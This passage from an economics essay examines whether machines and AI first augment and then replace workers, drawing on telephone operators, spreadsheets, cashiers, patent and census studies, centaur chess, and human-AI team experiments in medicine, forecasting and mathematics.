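National figures make the two situations even easier to confuse. The table gives census counts of operators in the telephone industry and the share of telephones in AT&T's system that had dial service.

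| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | AT&T telephones with a dial |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | none |
| 1920 | 135,000 | very few |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 32% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 60% |

The city-by-city comparison shows that the dial replaced operators wherever companies installed it. While almost a third of AT&T's telephones changed to the dial during the 1920s, the national number of operators still rose by about a third because the network was growing and most of it was still manual. From the national figures alone, the dial would look like the cash machine, which spread while banks hired more tellers.

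Converted exchanges still kept some operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. These jobs were harder and went to more experienced women. The share of operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from 68 percent in 1920 to 28 percent in 1940. Some operators used partly mechanical switchboards that linked manual exchanges to automatic ones. But for an ordinary local call, a machine with an operator was no better than a machine alone, so there was no augmentation period by the measure of joint performance.

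One can distinguish slow adoption from augmentation by looking at workplaces that already have the machine. If the machine augments workers, those workplaces still need them. If adoption is merely slow, the workers who keep their jobs are mostly in workplaces without the machine. Slow adoption can also end without any improvement in the machine, because a firm finishes reorganizing or the price falls.

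Slow adoption gives society time to adjust, but it doesn't necessarily give individual workers much. Almost sixty years passed between AT&T's first conversion and its last, but an operator had at most a few years between the decision to convert her exchange and the conversion itself. The pace was also hard to predict. People at a congressional hearing around 1940 were told that the whole service might be mechanical within a few years, but it took another 38.

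Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that connections between tasks also explain why firms adopted AI quickly for detecting fraud and recommending products but more slowly for discovering drugs. A firm that has not yet linked an AI agent to its records and approval procedures may keep all its staff, but that would not be evidence that the agent can't work without those workers.

### Accountants and bookkeeping clerks

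The electronic spreadsheet replaced people at one task but made people in a neighboring occupation more valuable. Before it, accountants and clerks worked out budgets by hand on paper with printed columns, and changing one figure could mean recalculating many others. VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet for personal computers, recalculated them automatically. According to a report carried by WFAE (2015), an American public radio station, VisiCalc's first registered owner was an accountant named Sneider, and the program did in seconds what had taken a person a day.

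Clients responded by asking for more calculations, such as what would happen if they hired more employees, borrowed more money or charged a little less. Each answer now cost much less, and demand for this kind of analysis was evidently elastic. The work also required accountants to choose sensible assumptions and explain the result, which the spreadsheet could not do. Accountants adopted spreadsheets fairly quickly. According to the Journal of Accountancy, they could finally throw away their paper pads when Lotus 1-2-3 came out a few years after VisiCalc.

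The clerks had done much of the arithmetic. BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* cites a count by the podcast Planet Money that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980, a net gain of 200,000 jobs. The spreadsheet didn't create all the new accounting jobs, since the economy grew a great deal over the same period and would have needed more accountants anyway.

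Current official figures show the same split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* counts 1,532,400 clerks in 2025 and forecasts that their number will fall 6 percent by 2035, because software lets fewer people do the same work. (Autor and Thompson's figure of 1.11 million for 2018 was evidently counted differently, so the higher 2025 figure does not show a recovery.) The bureau's *Accountants and Auditors* counts 1,579,800 accountants in 2024 and forecasts that their number will rise 5 percent by 2034. The bureau expects software, including AI, to take over routine work such as data entry without reducing demand for accountants.

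That forecast dates from August 2025, a long time ago by the standards of AI, and the Bureau's 2012 forecast for bank tellers was badly wrong. The number of accountants is also an imperfect sign of augmentation. The Bureau notes that public companies must have a certified accountant sign the documents they file with the financial regulator. That rule would keep some accountants employed even if software did the work better alone.

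Pay rose for the clerks who kept their jobs. The Bureau expects them to spend less time entering data and more time analyzing it, which would make their work more like an accountant's. But clerks who lost their jobs could not easily move into the new accounting jobs, which typically require a bachelor's degree. The median accountant earned $81,680 a year in May 2024, and the median clerk earned $50,670 in May 2025.

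### Cashiers

Shops began adopting barcode scanners in the 1970s. A scanner reads the code on a product and a computer looks up the price, so the cashier no longer has to find the price and key it in. The cashier still handles the goods, takes payment and deals with problems. The scanner therefore took over one task at the checkout and augmented the person doing the others.

Like AT&T, shops could not get the full benefit from the machine alone. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that shops also needed computer systems, stock-tracking software and new training for staff, and that suppliers had to print codes on their packaging. Scanning saved labor in managing the store as well as at the checkout.

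Self-checkout uses much the same technology but gives the cashier's remaining tasks to the customer. The machine does not have to pick up a bag of apples or find the barcode on a box, because the shopper does that without pay. The dial telephone similarly gave callers part of the operator's job, which some of them resented. A paid job can therefore disappear even though a person still has to do some of the work. The shopper and the machine can be slower than a cashier, as long as the shop saves enough in wages.

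Self-checkouts still need employees to oversee the machines and check the age of customers who buy alcohol or tobacco, but one person can watch several machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers* lists 3,106,300 cashiers in 2025, half a century after scanning began, and projects about 200,600 fewer by 2035. It attributes the decline to self-checkout and online shopping, although it projects growth in retail sales.

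The number of cashiers today shows that scanning did not eliminate the occupation, but it does not show whether scanning created or removed jobs on balance. The forecast decline is slow, at about 20,000 jobs a year, compared with 521,300 openings a year, almost all to replace cashiers who leave. Shops could shrink their staff at that rate by hiring slightly fewer people, without dismissing anyone. Telephone companies could not do this when they converted a whole city overnight.

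The table compares these occupations by what the machine did first to the people who held the jobs.

| Occupation and machine | Which effect came first | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators, mechanical switching | Substitution | Nearly 60 years across AT&T's network, but immediate in each exchange | AT&T ran out of manual exchanges to convert |
| Bookkeeping clerks, spreadsheet | Substitution for many, with higher pay for those who stayed | Since about 1980 | Still under way |
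| Accountants, spreadsheet | Augmentation | Since about 1980 | Has not ended |
| Cashiers, barcode scanner | Augmentation at the checkout | Since the 1970s | Continues at staffed checkouts, which self-checkout and online shopping are replacing |

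## What studies of many occupations show

The last two sections covered only a handful of several hundred occupations, and most of the famous ones became famous because of how they ended. Suppose machines help the workers in 100 occupations and later replace them in ten, while in two other occupations machines replace the workers from the start. Workers remain in 90 of the 100 occupations that got help, but hardly anyone writes about those because nothing dramatic happened. Someone who studies only the twelve replacements will find that help came first in ten, and may wrongly conclude that help reliably leads to replacement.

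Steep declines are unusual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed 669 American occupations from 1999 to 2018. Only 21 of them, which held 1 percent of all jobs in 1999, shrank by half or more per decade, and about 15 percent shrank by at least a quarter. Bank tellers, whose numbers have fallen by about 28 percent a decade since 2007, would belong to that 15 percent. About half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10 percent a decade.

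Writers who choose examples in advance can also be wrong. The Bureau collected 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had cited as vulnerable to robots and AI. Between 2008 and 2018, employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for all occupations. The data end before the current generation of AI, so they test those writers' judgment but don't show how the same occupations are doing now.

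### One occupation in 271

A count of every occupation avoids this problem. Bessen's finding that only elevator operators lost their occupation mainly to automation comes from such a count. He checked what had happened by 2010 to each of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census. Many others had disappeared, but for different reasons. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because fewer people wanted to live in boardinghouses, and telegraph operators disappeared because the telegraph became obsolete. Over sixty years that included the spread of the computer, automation almost never took over all of an occupation's work.

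The count is coarse, however. An occupation that loses 90 percent of its jobs still counts as surviving, so telephone operators are not among the losses. Bessen leaves out occupations that disappeared because a whole technology became obsolete. That makes sense if the question is whether a machine can do all of a person's work, but a telegraph operator who lost the job to the telephone was no better off than if an automatic telegraph had taken it. Bessen also does not count shifting work to customers as automation, and gives the airline ticket kiosk as an example. By that rule, self-checkout would not count as automating cashiers.

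Complete automation has come more slowly than forecasters expected. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, together with a group of machine learning researchers, judged that the technology of the day could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Three years later, Bessen found that none of the 37 had disappeared. Three years is a short test, but the forecasters were judging technology that already existed.

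Bessen also compared employment growth across occupations since 1980. An average level of computer use was associated with about 1.7 percent more growth a year. But an occupation grew more slowly if other workers in the same industry used computers, and with that effect included, the gain was only 0.45 percent a year. For example, desktop publishing software augmented designers by letting them do work that typesetters had done. Designers used to send page layouts to typesetters, then send them back with corrections. Once designers could set the type themselves on a computer, the number of designers grew and the number of typesetters fell.

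### Two centuries of patents

Counting occupations that disappear leaves out what happens to those that remain. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much new inventions overlapped with the work of each American occupation, and whether employment in that occupation then grew or shrank. It used patents issued since 1836 and census figures since 1850.

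Most jobs have no official description from before 1939, so the researchers had a language model with web search list each occupation's tasks in each decade, about fourteen per occupation. They converted the tasks and patent summaries into vectors that represent meaning. They counted a task as exposed to a patent if the two were more alike than 95 percent of task-patent pairs.

Let *e*ⱼ be the percentage of a period's patents to which task *j* is exposed. For an occupation with *n* tasks, the study uses the average exposure *m* and its concentration *C*:

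*m* = (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n*

*C* = [(*e*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*e*ₙ − *m*)²]/*n*

Suppose two occupations have ten tasks each. In the first, every task is exposed to 5 percent of the patents. In the second, two tasks are exposed to 25 percent and the other eight to none. Average exposure is 5 percent in both, but concentration is 0 in the first and 100 in the second. Workers in the second occupation can spend more time on the eight tasks that aren't exposed.

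The results fit that reasoning. The researchers measure average exposure and concentration in standard deviations, which show how much occupations typically differ from the average. When average exposure was one standard deviation higher, employment grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over the following decade. When concentration was one standard deviation higher and average exposure was the same, employment grew by 6 to 7 points more. If comparable occupations grew by 20 percent, an occupation with average exposure one standard deviation higher would grow by about 8 percent. If its concentration were also one standard deviation higher, it would grow by about 14 percent.

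Inventors may aim at occupations that are already changing, which would make patents look like the cause of changes that began for other reasons. To check for this, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the patenting they could predict from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology, and the estimates barely changed.

The two measures explain only about 2 percent of the differences in growth between occupations in a given decade, so they are still a poor basis for forecasting any single job. The method also compares occupations with one another, so it cannot show whether technology raised or lowered total employment.

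The economist Christina Patterson, commenting on the study, doubts that the benefit of concentration comes from workers moving to other tasks. She asked a language model to list the tasks of a 1920s telephone operator and got twelve, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. Most were parts of one task, connecting calls, so the dial would appear to affect many tasks although it took over a single central one. Exposure might look concentrated mainly when a machine affects only minor tasks. Concentration would then go with smaller losses because the main part of the job had survived, even if no worker moved to other tasks. The researchers replied that important tasks may be split into more entries on the lists and so get more weight, and that they had found similar results in related work with official weights.

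Patterson's objection matters for the complement view because, if she is right, the study supports the claim that people keep their jobs while machines don't do the core work, but not the claim that people become more valuable as machines take over that work.

William Kerr, another commentator, points out that the inventions that matter most to coal miners are solar panels and batteries, which do not resemble a miner's tasks. The method would probably have missed the smartphone's effect on bank tellers for the same reason.

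### When machines turned against office work

Liu and colleagues also separated manual, cognitive and interpersonal tasks. The table shows, for each kind of task, how employment changed over the next decade in occupations where those tasks were more exposed.

| Exposed tasks | 1910–1970 | 1960–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Losses | Losses |
| Cognitive | Gains | Losses |
| Interpersonal | No clear link | No clear link |

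In cognitive work, technology seems to have helped workers first and replaced them later. This shift is clearest over ten years. When the researchers allow for concentration, the twenty-year estimates for both periods are too imprecise to be sure of.

A change in the kind of technology explains this pattern better than a single technology maturing from helping workers to replacing them. The power loom, similarly, was a different machine from the spinning mule, not an improved version of it. An early patent for a calculating machine matched the accountant's task of preparing financial statements, while patents for electronic commerce late in the century matched the work of billing clerks. Liu and colleagues conclude that machines before the computer made cognitive work more productive but could not do it, whereas software could do some of it, probably the routine part.

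Manual work shows no such reversal. Any helping stage must have come before 1910. The estimates for 1880 to 1920 are close to zero, but the census changed its definitions of occupations so much in those years that we can't tell from the estimates whether there was one.

A more direct test of the order is to follow the same inventions over time. If machines usually helped an occupation's workers first and replaced them later, employment should rise for a while after a wave of relevant patents and then fall. Liu and colleagues tracked the effect of each decade's patents for up to fifty years. On average, broad exposure was associated with employment losses in the first decade, and the losses grew before leveling off after about five decades. The benefit of concentrated exposure also grew, and neither effect changed direction.

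This counts against the sequence as a general rule, though not decisively. An average can hide occupations that gained first and lost later, and employment depends on customer demand as well as on what machines can do. Patents can also come long before the machines are in use. The barcode was patented in 1952, two decades before shops began scanning.

The researchers apply their model to AI by assuming that it will substitute for cognitive tasks that need little experience. The model predicts that over a decade, demand for the most educated occupations will fall by about 0.65 percent a year relative to the least educated, a partial reversal of the twentieth century's pattern. Most of that result follows from the assumption. Kerr says that if AI develops together with robotics, "all bets are off" about which occupations are most threatened.

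### Where new jobs came from

Both studies so far concern occupations that already existed, while *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) looks for new ones. When Americans describe their jobs on the census, clerks match the descriptions to an index of about 30,000 titles, and the Census Bureau adds a title once enough people use it. It added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. The researchers compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 to see which occupations were gaining new specialties.

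They then compared the text of American patents since 1920 with two descriptions of each occupation. They classed a patent as automating if it resembled the tasks that workers performed, and as augmenting if it resembled the occupation's titles, which reflect what the workers produce. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matched the tasks of mail handlers and counted as automating, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the title of fingernail technician and counted as augmenting. A patent could be both or neither. Augmentation here means improving or extending what an occupation offers customers, which is narrower than raising a worker's output by any means.

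New job titles appeared mostly in occupations with many augmenting patents, and automating patents did not predict them. Employment and total wages grew in occupations exposed to augmenting patents and shrank in those exposed to automating ones. To test whether the patents caused these changes, Autor and colleagues used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and again found that augmenting patents raised employment while automating patents lowered it.

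The two kinds of patent tended to arrive in the same occupations. That is hard to reconcile with a stage in which technology helps workers followed by one in which it replaces them. It supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's view that displacement and the creation of new tasks work against each other throughout.

The researchers estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers. These figures are approximate because the census does not publish the number of people with each title. The researchers assumed that if half of an occupation's titles are new, half of its workers hold them. When they tested this on records from 1940, the number of workers with new titles rose less than in proportion to the number of new titles, so 60 percent may be too high. MIT reports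 a later estimate by the same researchers that 18 percent of workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. The later starting date explains at least some of the difference.

From about 1940 to 1980, new job titles appeared in much the same occupations as existing jobs, including middle-paid factory and office work. Since then they have appeared mostly in well-paid professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid services. Automating patents also seem to have reduced employment more strongly after 1980, while the effect of augmenting patents did not grow to match. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures of exposure are too rough for a firm conclusion about this.

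New work may also help workers only temporarily. It pays more than other work because few people have the expertise it requires, and the pay advantage fades as more people acquire that expertise, according to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*. Wages in a new specialty can therefore fall back even if no machine takes over the work.

### Frequency, time and warning

The evidence on frequency supports a weaker claim than "augmentation comes first". Between 1950 and 2010, machines nearly always took over part of an occupation's work and left the rest to people. But workers who kept some tasks did not necessarily gain from the machines, and broad exposure was associated with job losses from the first decade. The census count is also hard to reconcile with the idea that help from machines usually leads to complete replacement within a few decades. If it did, more than one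 of the 271 occupations should have disappeared.

None of these studies can date the end of an augmentation period, because none compares a person and a machine working together with the machine alone. Liu and colleagues do provide some evidence on whether workers had time to adjust. When average exposure was one standard deviation higher, the number of workers aged 46 to 65 who remained in the occupation fell by about 11 percentage points more over a decade. The figure was about 7 points for those aged 26 to 45 and about 2 points for those aged 16 to 25, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An occupation could shrink painlessly if young people stopped entering it and everyone else stayed until retirement, but here the losses were greatest among older workers, who had the fewest years left to use a new skill.

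The Bureau of Labor Statistics' comparison of its own forecasts with the results partly tests whether people can foresee an occupation's decline, which the patent and census studies do not test. The bureau's forecast for 2008 to 2018 was almost exactly right for the 27 supposedly vulnerable occupations taken together, but far off for some of them individually.

| Occupation | Forecast change, 2008–2018 | Actual change |
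|---|---|---|
| All 27 together | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

Changes in how the Bureau classifies jobs may account for some of the errors. Even so, forecasters with detailed data on every occupation expected the number of ticket agents to grow in a decade when it fell by a fifth, and they missed most of the decline in telemarketing.

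## Do people still add anything once the machine is better?

Studies of jobs and patents don't compare a person using a machine with the machine alone. Chess players have been able to make that comparison for decades, because games have clear results and some tournaments let people use any help they like.

### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. By 2006 programs on commercially available computers were beating the best players too. Yet people went on contributing even when the programs were stronger than any person. Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments admitted people, programs, and teams of both, which players called centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a centaur consistently took first place.

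In June 2005, two amateurs with three computers beat teams of grandmasters in a freestyle chess tournament, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported. Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes Kasparov, who attributed the win to the amateurs' skill at directing their computers. He thought a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone.

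Two years later the advantage looked smaller. Mission Control, a 32-processor machine playing without human help, came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying round of the sixth tournament (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). A team led by the programmer Vasik Rajlich then won the final, and Mission Control finished sixth (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). The final had ten entrants, so luck may explain some of the difference.

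Tournament victories also depend on the quality of the computers as well as the person's contribution. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, from 2013, to analyze the moves in 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entrants had 85 of the 100 best performances when measured by how often they chose the move the program rated best. By the average size of their mistakes, they did slightly worse than the computers. It is therefore less clear that centaurs were superior than their victories suggest.

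People disagree about when the human contribution disappeared. In a comment reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), Gwern, a writer on AI, argued that the centaur era in chess lasted "barely a decade". Gwern thought it lasted a year at best in the board game Go after a program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But the freestyle chess tournaments stopped in 2008, so their results cannot show when the era ended in chess.

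Correspondence chess suggests a later date. Players have days for each move, and the rules allow computers. After winning the world championship, Edwards wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that a hardworking player could still outdo the programs until about two years earlier. In 2017, for example, he beat the Russian champion with a move that both people and programs had overlooked, and that seemed at first glance to lose a piece. Neural-network programs then closed most of these gaps. Edwards won the championship with only two more wins than losses, and one win came from a clerical error.

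In another game from that final, Edwards saw a long plan that he thought would win, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He tried something else and drew anyway. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that draws now make up about 98 percent of games in many correspondence tournaments.

So many draws could mean that people no longer add anything, or that the programs play so well that even a real contribution rarely changes the result. The survival of correspondence chess doesn't show which explanation is right, because a player can always copy the program's move and do as well as the program. A better test would match champions using a computer against novices who copy every move from an identical one. None of these accounts reports such a test, so one could reasonably date the end of augmentation in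 chess anywhere from about 2007 to the early 2020s, or later if small contributions remain.

### When a weaker partner makes the team worse

A person who can always copy the machine's answer can do worse than the machine only by overruling it. To do better, the person has to recognize when the machine is wrong and have a better answer.

Suppose an AI answers a fraction *p* of questions correctly. The person corrects a fraction *h* of its wrong answers, but also replaces a fraction *f* of its right answers with wrong ones. The team is then right in a fraction

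*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

of cases, and it beats the AI alone only if

*h*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

The table shows what happens over 1,000 questions as the AI improves, if a person keeps correcting 60 percent of its mistakes and changing 4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

| AI alone, right answers | Right answers the person spoils | Wrong answers the person corrects | Team, right answers |
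|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 32 | 120 | 888 |
| 900 | 36 | 60 | 924 |
| 950 | 38 | 30 | 942 |
| 975 | 39 | 15 | 951 |

The person stops helping when the AI reaches 93.75 percent accuracy. Beyond that point, they spoil more right answers than they correct mistakes. The team's score still rises as the AI improves, so a manager who tracks only that score would not notice that the AI would now do better alone. A more cautious person, who corrects 30 percent of the mistakes and spoils 1 percent of the right answers, would help until the AI reached about 97 percent.

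Shoresh and Loewenstein studied the same difficulty with simulated chess teams. They paired a program that imitates human players with one that had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. When the partners were about equally strong, they scored 0.40 and 0.35 alone against a common opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. With a manager trained to recognize which partner to trust, the team scored 0.54. As the self-taught program got stronger, the team's advantage disappeared.

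Even in very unequal teams, a manager that could simulate the opponent's replies found moves by the weaker program that improved the result. No real player could foresee a game that way, but the simulation shows that a partner's contribution can still have value after it has become impossible to use.

A person may also misjudge how much of the machine's evidence is new. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI that each hold some clues to the right answer. If the person weighed all the evidence perfectly, the team would be at least as accurate as either partner, and more accurate unless the AI already had all of the person's clues. But people who treat the clues they share with the AI as independent evidence count those clues twice.

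Suppose the person has 20 equally informative clues and the AI has 80, including 16 of the person's. If the person alone is right 76 percent of the time, the model gives these results:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 76.0% |
| AI alone | 92.1% |
| Person who weighs both sources perfectly | 92.3% |
| Person who counts the shared clues twice | 91.6% |
| Person who also gives the AI's evidence 28.5% of full weight | 87.2% |

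Perfect judgment would add only 0.2 points to what the AI achieves alone, while ordinary errors of judgment subtract much more. The 28.5 percent is an estimate from real data. Kong and colleagues analyzed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two AI models. Help from AI raised accuracy by 21 points, but the stronger model, GPT-4o, would have done better alone than with a person. With the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, teams were at about the point where the person no longer improves the result. People behaved nearly the same way with both models, so the difference came from the model. Both models were old by the end of 2026.

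### What experiments on teams have found

The largest review of such experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers work published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most current AI systems existed. It screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review expresses the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference in performance in standard deviations.

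| What the team is compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of choices | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that create something | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, when it is the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when it is the AI | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the two together usually did worse than the better of them alone. Teams showed a gain on creative tasks, but it rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Even so, results on creative tasks did differ reliably from results on tasks that involved making a choice. Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference.

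Across two tasks in one experiment, people and an AI working together beat the AI alone only where people were better than the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

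In more than 95 percent of the systems in the review, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, as workplaces commonly do. The review also left out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone. It is therefore good evidence about people who approve or reject an AI's answers, but weaker evidence about people who share a job with AI.

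People can still help an AI that is much better than they are. In the question-answering contest that *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes, people alone answered little more than a third of the questions correctly, but teams of people and AI answered 81.7 percent. Picking the best AI on each team for every question would have given only about three quarters. Like the amateurs who won at freestyle chess, people mostly helped by deciding which machine to believe, and only 7.7 percent of final answers differed from both AI responses.

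Pairing a person with a machine can beat the better of the two only if they make different mistakes. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) calculate a limit on the correlation between the partners' errors, above which no rule for choosing between their answers can beat the better partner. The limit is about 0.75 when there are two possible answers, but only 0.19 when there are sixteen. Their formula is approximate for very accurate partners, and it does not cover conversations in which the partners arrive at an answer neither had before.

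### Doctors with AI

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent, compared with 76 percent for doctors using it and 74 percent for doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

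Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases like those that generalists refer to specialists. Each physician wrote two plans without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they chose. Access to AI improved the plans modestly, but physicians who used it still scored below the leading models working alone.

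The physicians exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the AI and left out many of its good recommendations. If they had added everything it recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's answers. The physicians evidently knew useful things that the AI had missed, but a second AI might have supplied some of them. When Wu and colleagues had models from different companies review one another's work, the plans became safer, as long as a strong model did the final review.

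The result can also depend on what researchers measure. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts used AI to find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They typically did no better than the AI at identifying individual awakenings. But when they used it to check their work, they often got more accurate totals, which matter for diagnosis.

Radiologists have trusted AI both too little and too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. In another, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.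 In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) warns that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's errors.

None of this has made radiologists easy to replace. Ten years after Hinton's advice to stop training them, *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a continuing shortage of radiologists and growing numbers of scans. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, which mainly shows demand for scans, since technicians operate the scanners. The shortage of radiologists doesn't show that a radiologist improves on the AI's reading, because reading scans is only part of the job.

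### Forecasting: a gap that closed in a year

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on questions about politics, business, science and other subjects. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

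| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Over the first four rounds, the gap seemed to widen if anything, though the scores were too uncertain to establish a trend. In mid-2025, they gave little reason to expect near equality by the following spring. The summer difference is small enough to be due to chance. Individual professionals did somewhat better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, according to Metaculus, and four did in summer.

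Other comparisons have had similar results. The researchers who run ForecastBench, a test that includes elite human forecasters, concluded in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people took the top two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, an open contest. AI systems took the top two in the summer contest, according to AFP.

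Augmentation could continue after an AI matches human performance. If a person and an AI have equally large errors and the correlation between those errors is *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + *r*)/2. With *r* at 0.6, the average has an expected squared error 20 percent lower than either forecast alone. Even when the AI is better, the person's forecast deserves some weight as long as *r* is smaller than the AI's typical error divided by the person's. If the AI's errors were half as large as the person's, *r* would have to be below 0.5.

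Adding weaker forecasters to a team without adjusting their weight can make its forecasts much worse. A team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 in summer, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The Metaculus comparison sets professionals against bots, with no separate team that combines them, but the professionals may already be using AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that top forecasters use it for research and to supplement their own analysis. De Neufville works with a company that builds forecasting AI. If the Metaculus professionals also used AI, then people with AI only narrowly beat AI alone, and the augmentation period in forecasting was nearly over by the summer of 2026.

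### Mathematics with and without a guide

In mathematics, AI now produces important results both with and without close human guidance. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. In those cases, people chose the problem and could check the answer but did little to guide the work.

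Mathematicians contributed more to other results that autumn. On December 2 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a long-standing problem in number theory. Radar Digital reports that a team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

These results don't show how much the guidance added. Pagano's agents might have found the proof without him, or might have spent months on the wrong approach. With single prompts, the model at least partly solved about 9 percent of the problems, but a mathematician working with it might have solved many more. A fair comparison would give the same model the same problems and computing time, with and without a mathematician. Without that comparison, we know that some research results no longer require people, but not whether people still help with the rest.

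### Closed games and open-ended work

If augmentation in chess began with the 1998 events in León, Spain, where top players first used computers, it lasted about ten to twenty-five years. In Go it lasted at most about a year. How long it lasts depends on how quickly the machine passes through the range in which a person can still improve its results. In the example with 1,000 questions, the AI's error rate has to fall from 20 percent to 6.25 percent before the person starts to make the results worse. That takes more than eight years if the error rate halves every five years, and about twenty months if it halves every year.

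Closed games should favor the machine, because everything that matters is on the board and a program can learn by playing itself millions of times. A reader of avturchin's post objected that such games are a poor guide to the rest of human work. Gwern replied that people had happily generalized from chess when the game seemed to favor human-machine partnership. That complaint about inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that closed games are a good guide to other work.

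Open-ended work can keep people useful for longer because they may know things the AI does not, such as what a patient said in the examination room or what a client really wants. Kong and colleagues' reasoning implies that a person can in principle improve on an AI of any ability, as long as some of this evidence is new to the AI. But employers can often give the AI the missing records or let it listen to the conversation. In forecasting, which is also open-ended, AI now gathers evidence that most people would miss. For example, de Neufville mentions an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

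Open-ended work is therefore a reason to expect longer augmentation periods, but it doesn't guarantee them. These periods may also end without anyone noticing. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers mostly test AI alone against people alone, because experiments with mixed teams are slower and more expensive. A firm that wants to know whether its staff still improve on the AI's work would have to let the AI do some of the work alone and compare the results.

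## Is AI at work moving from help to delegation?

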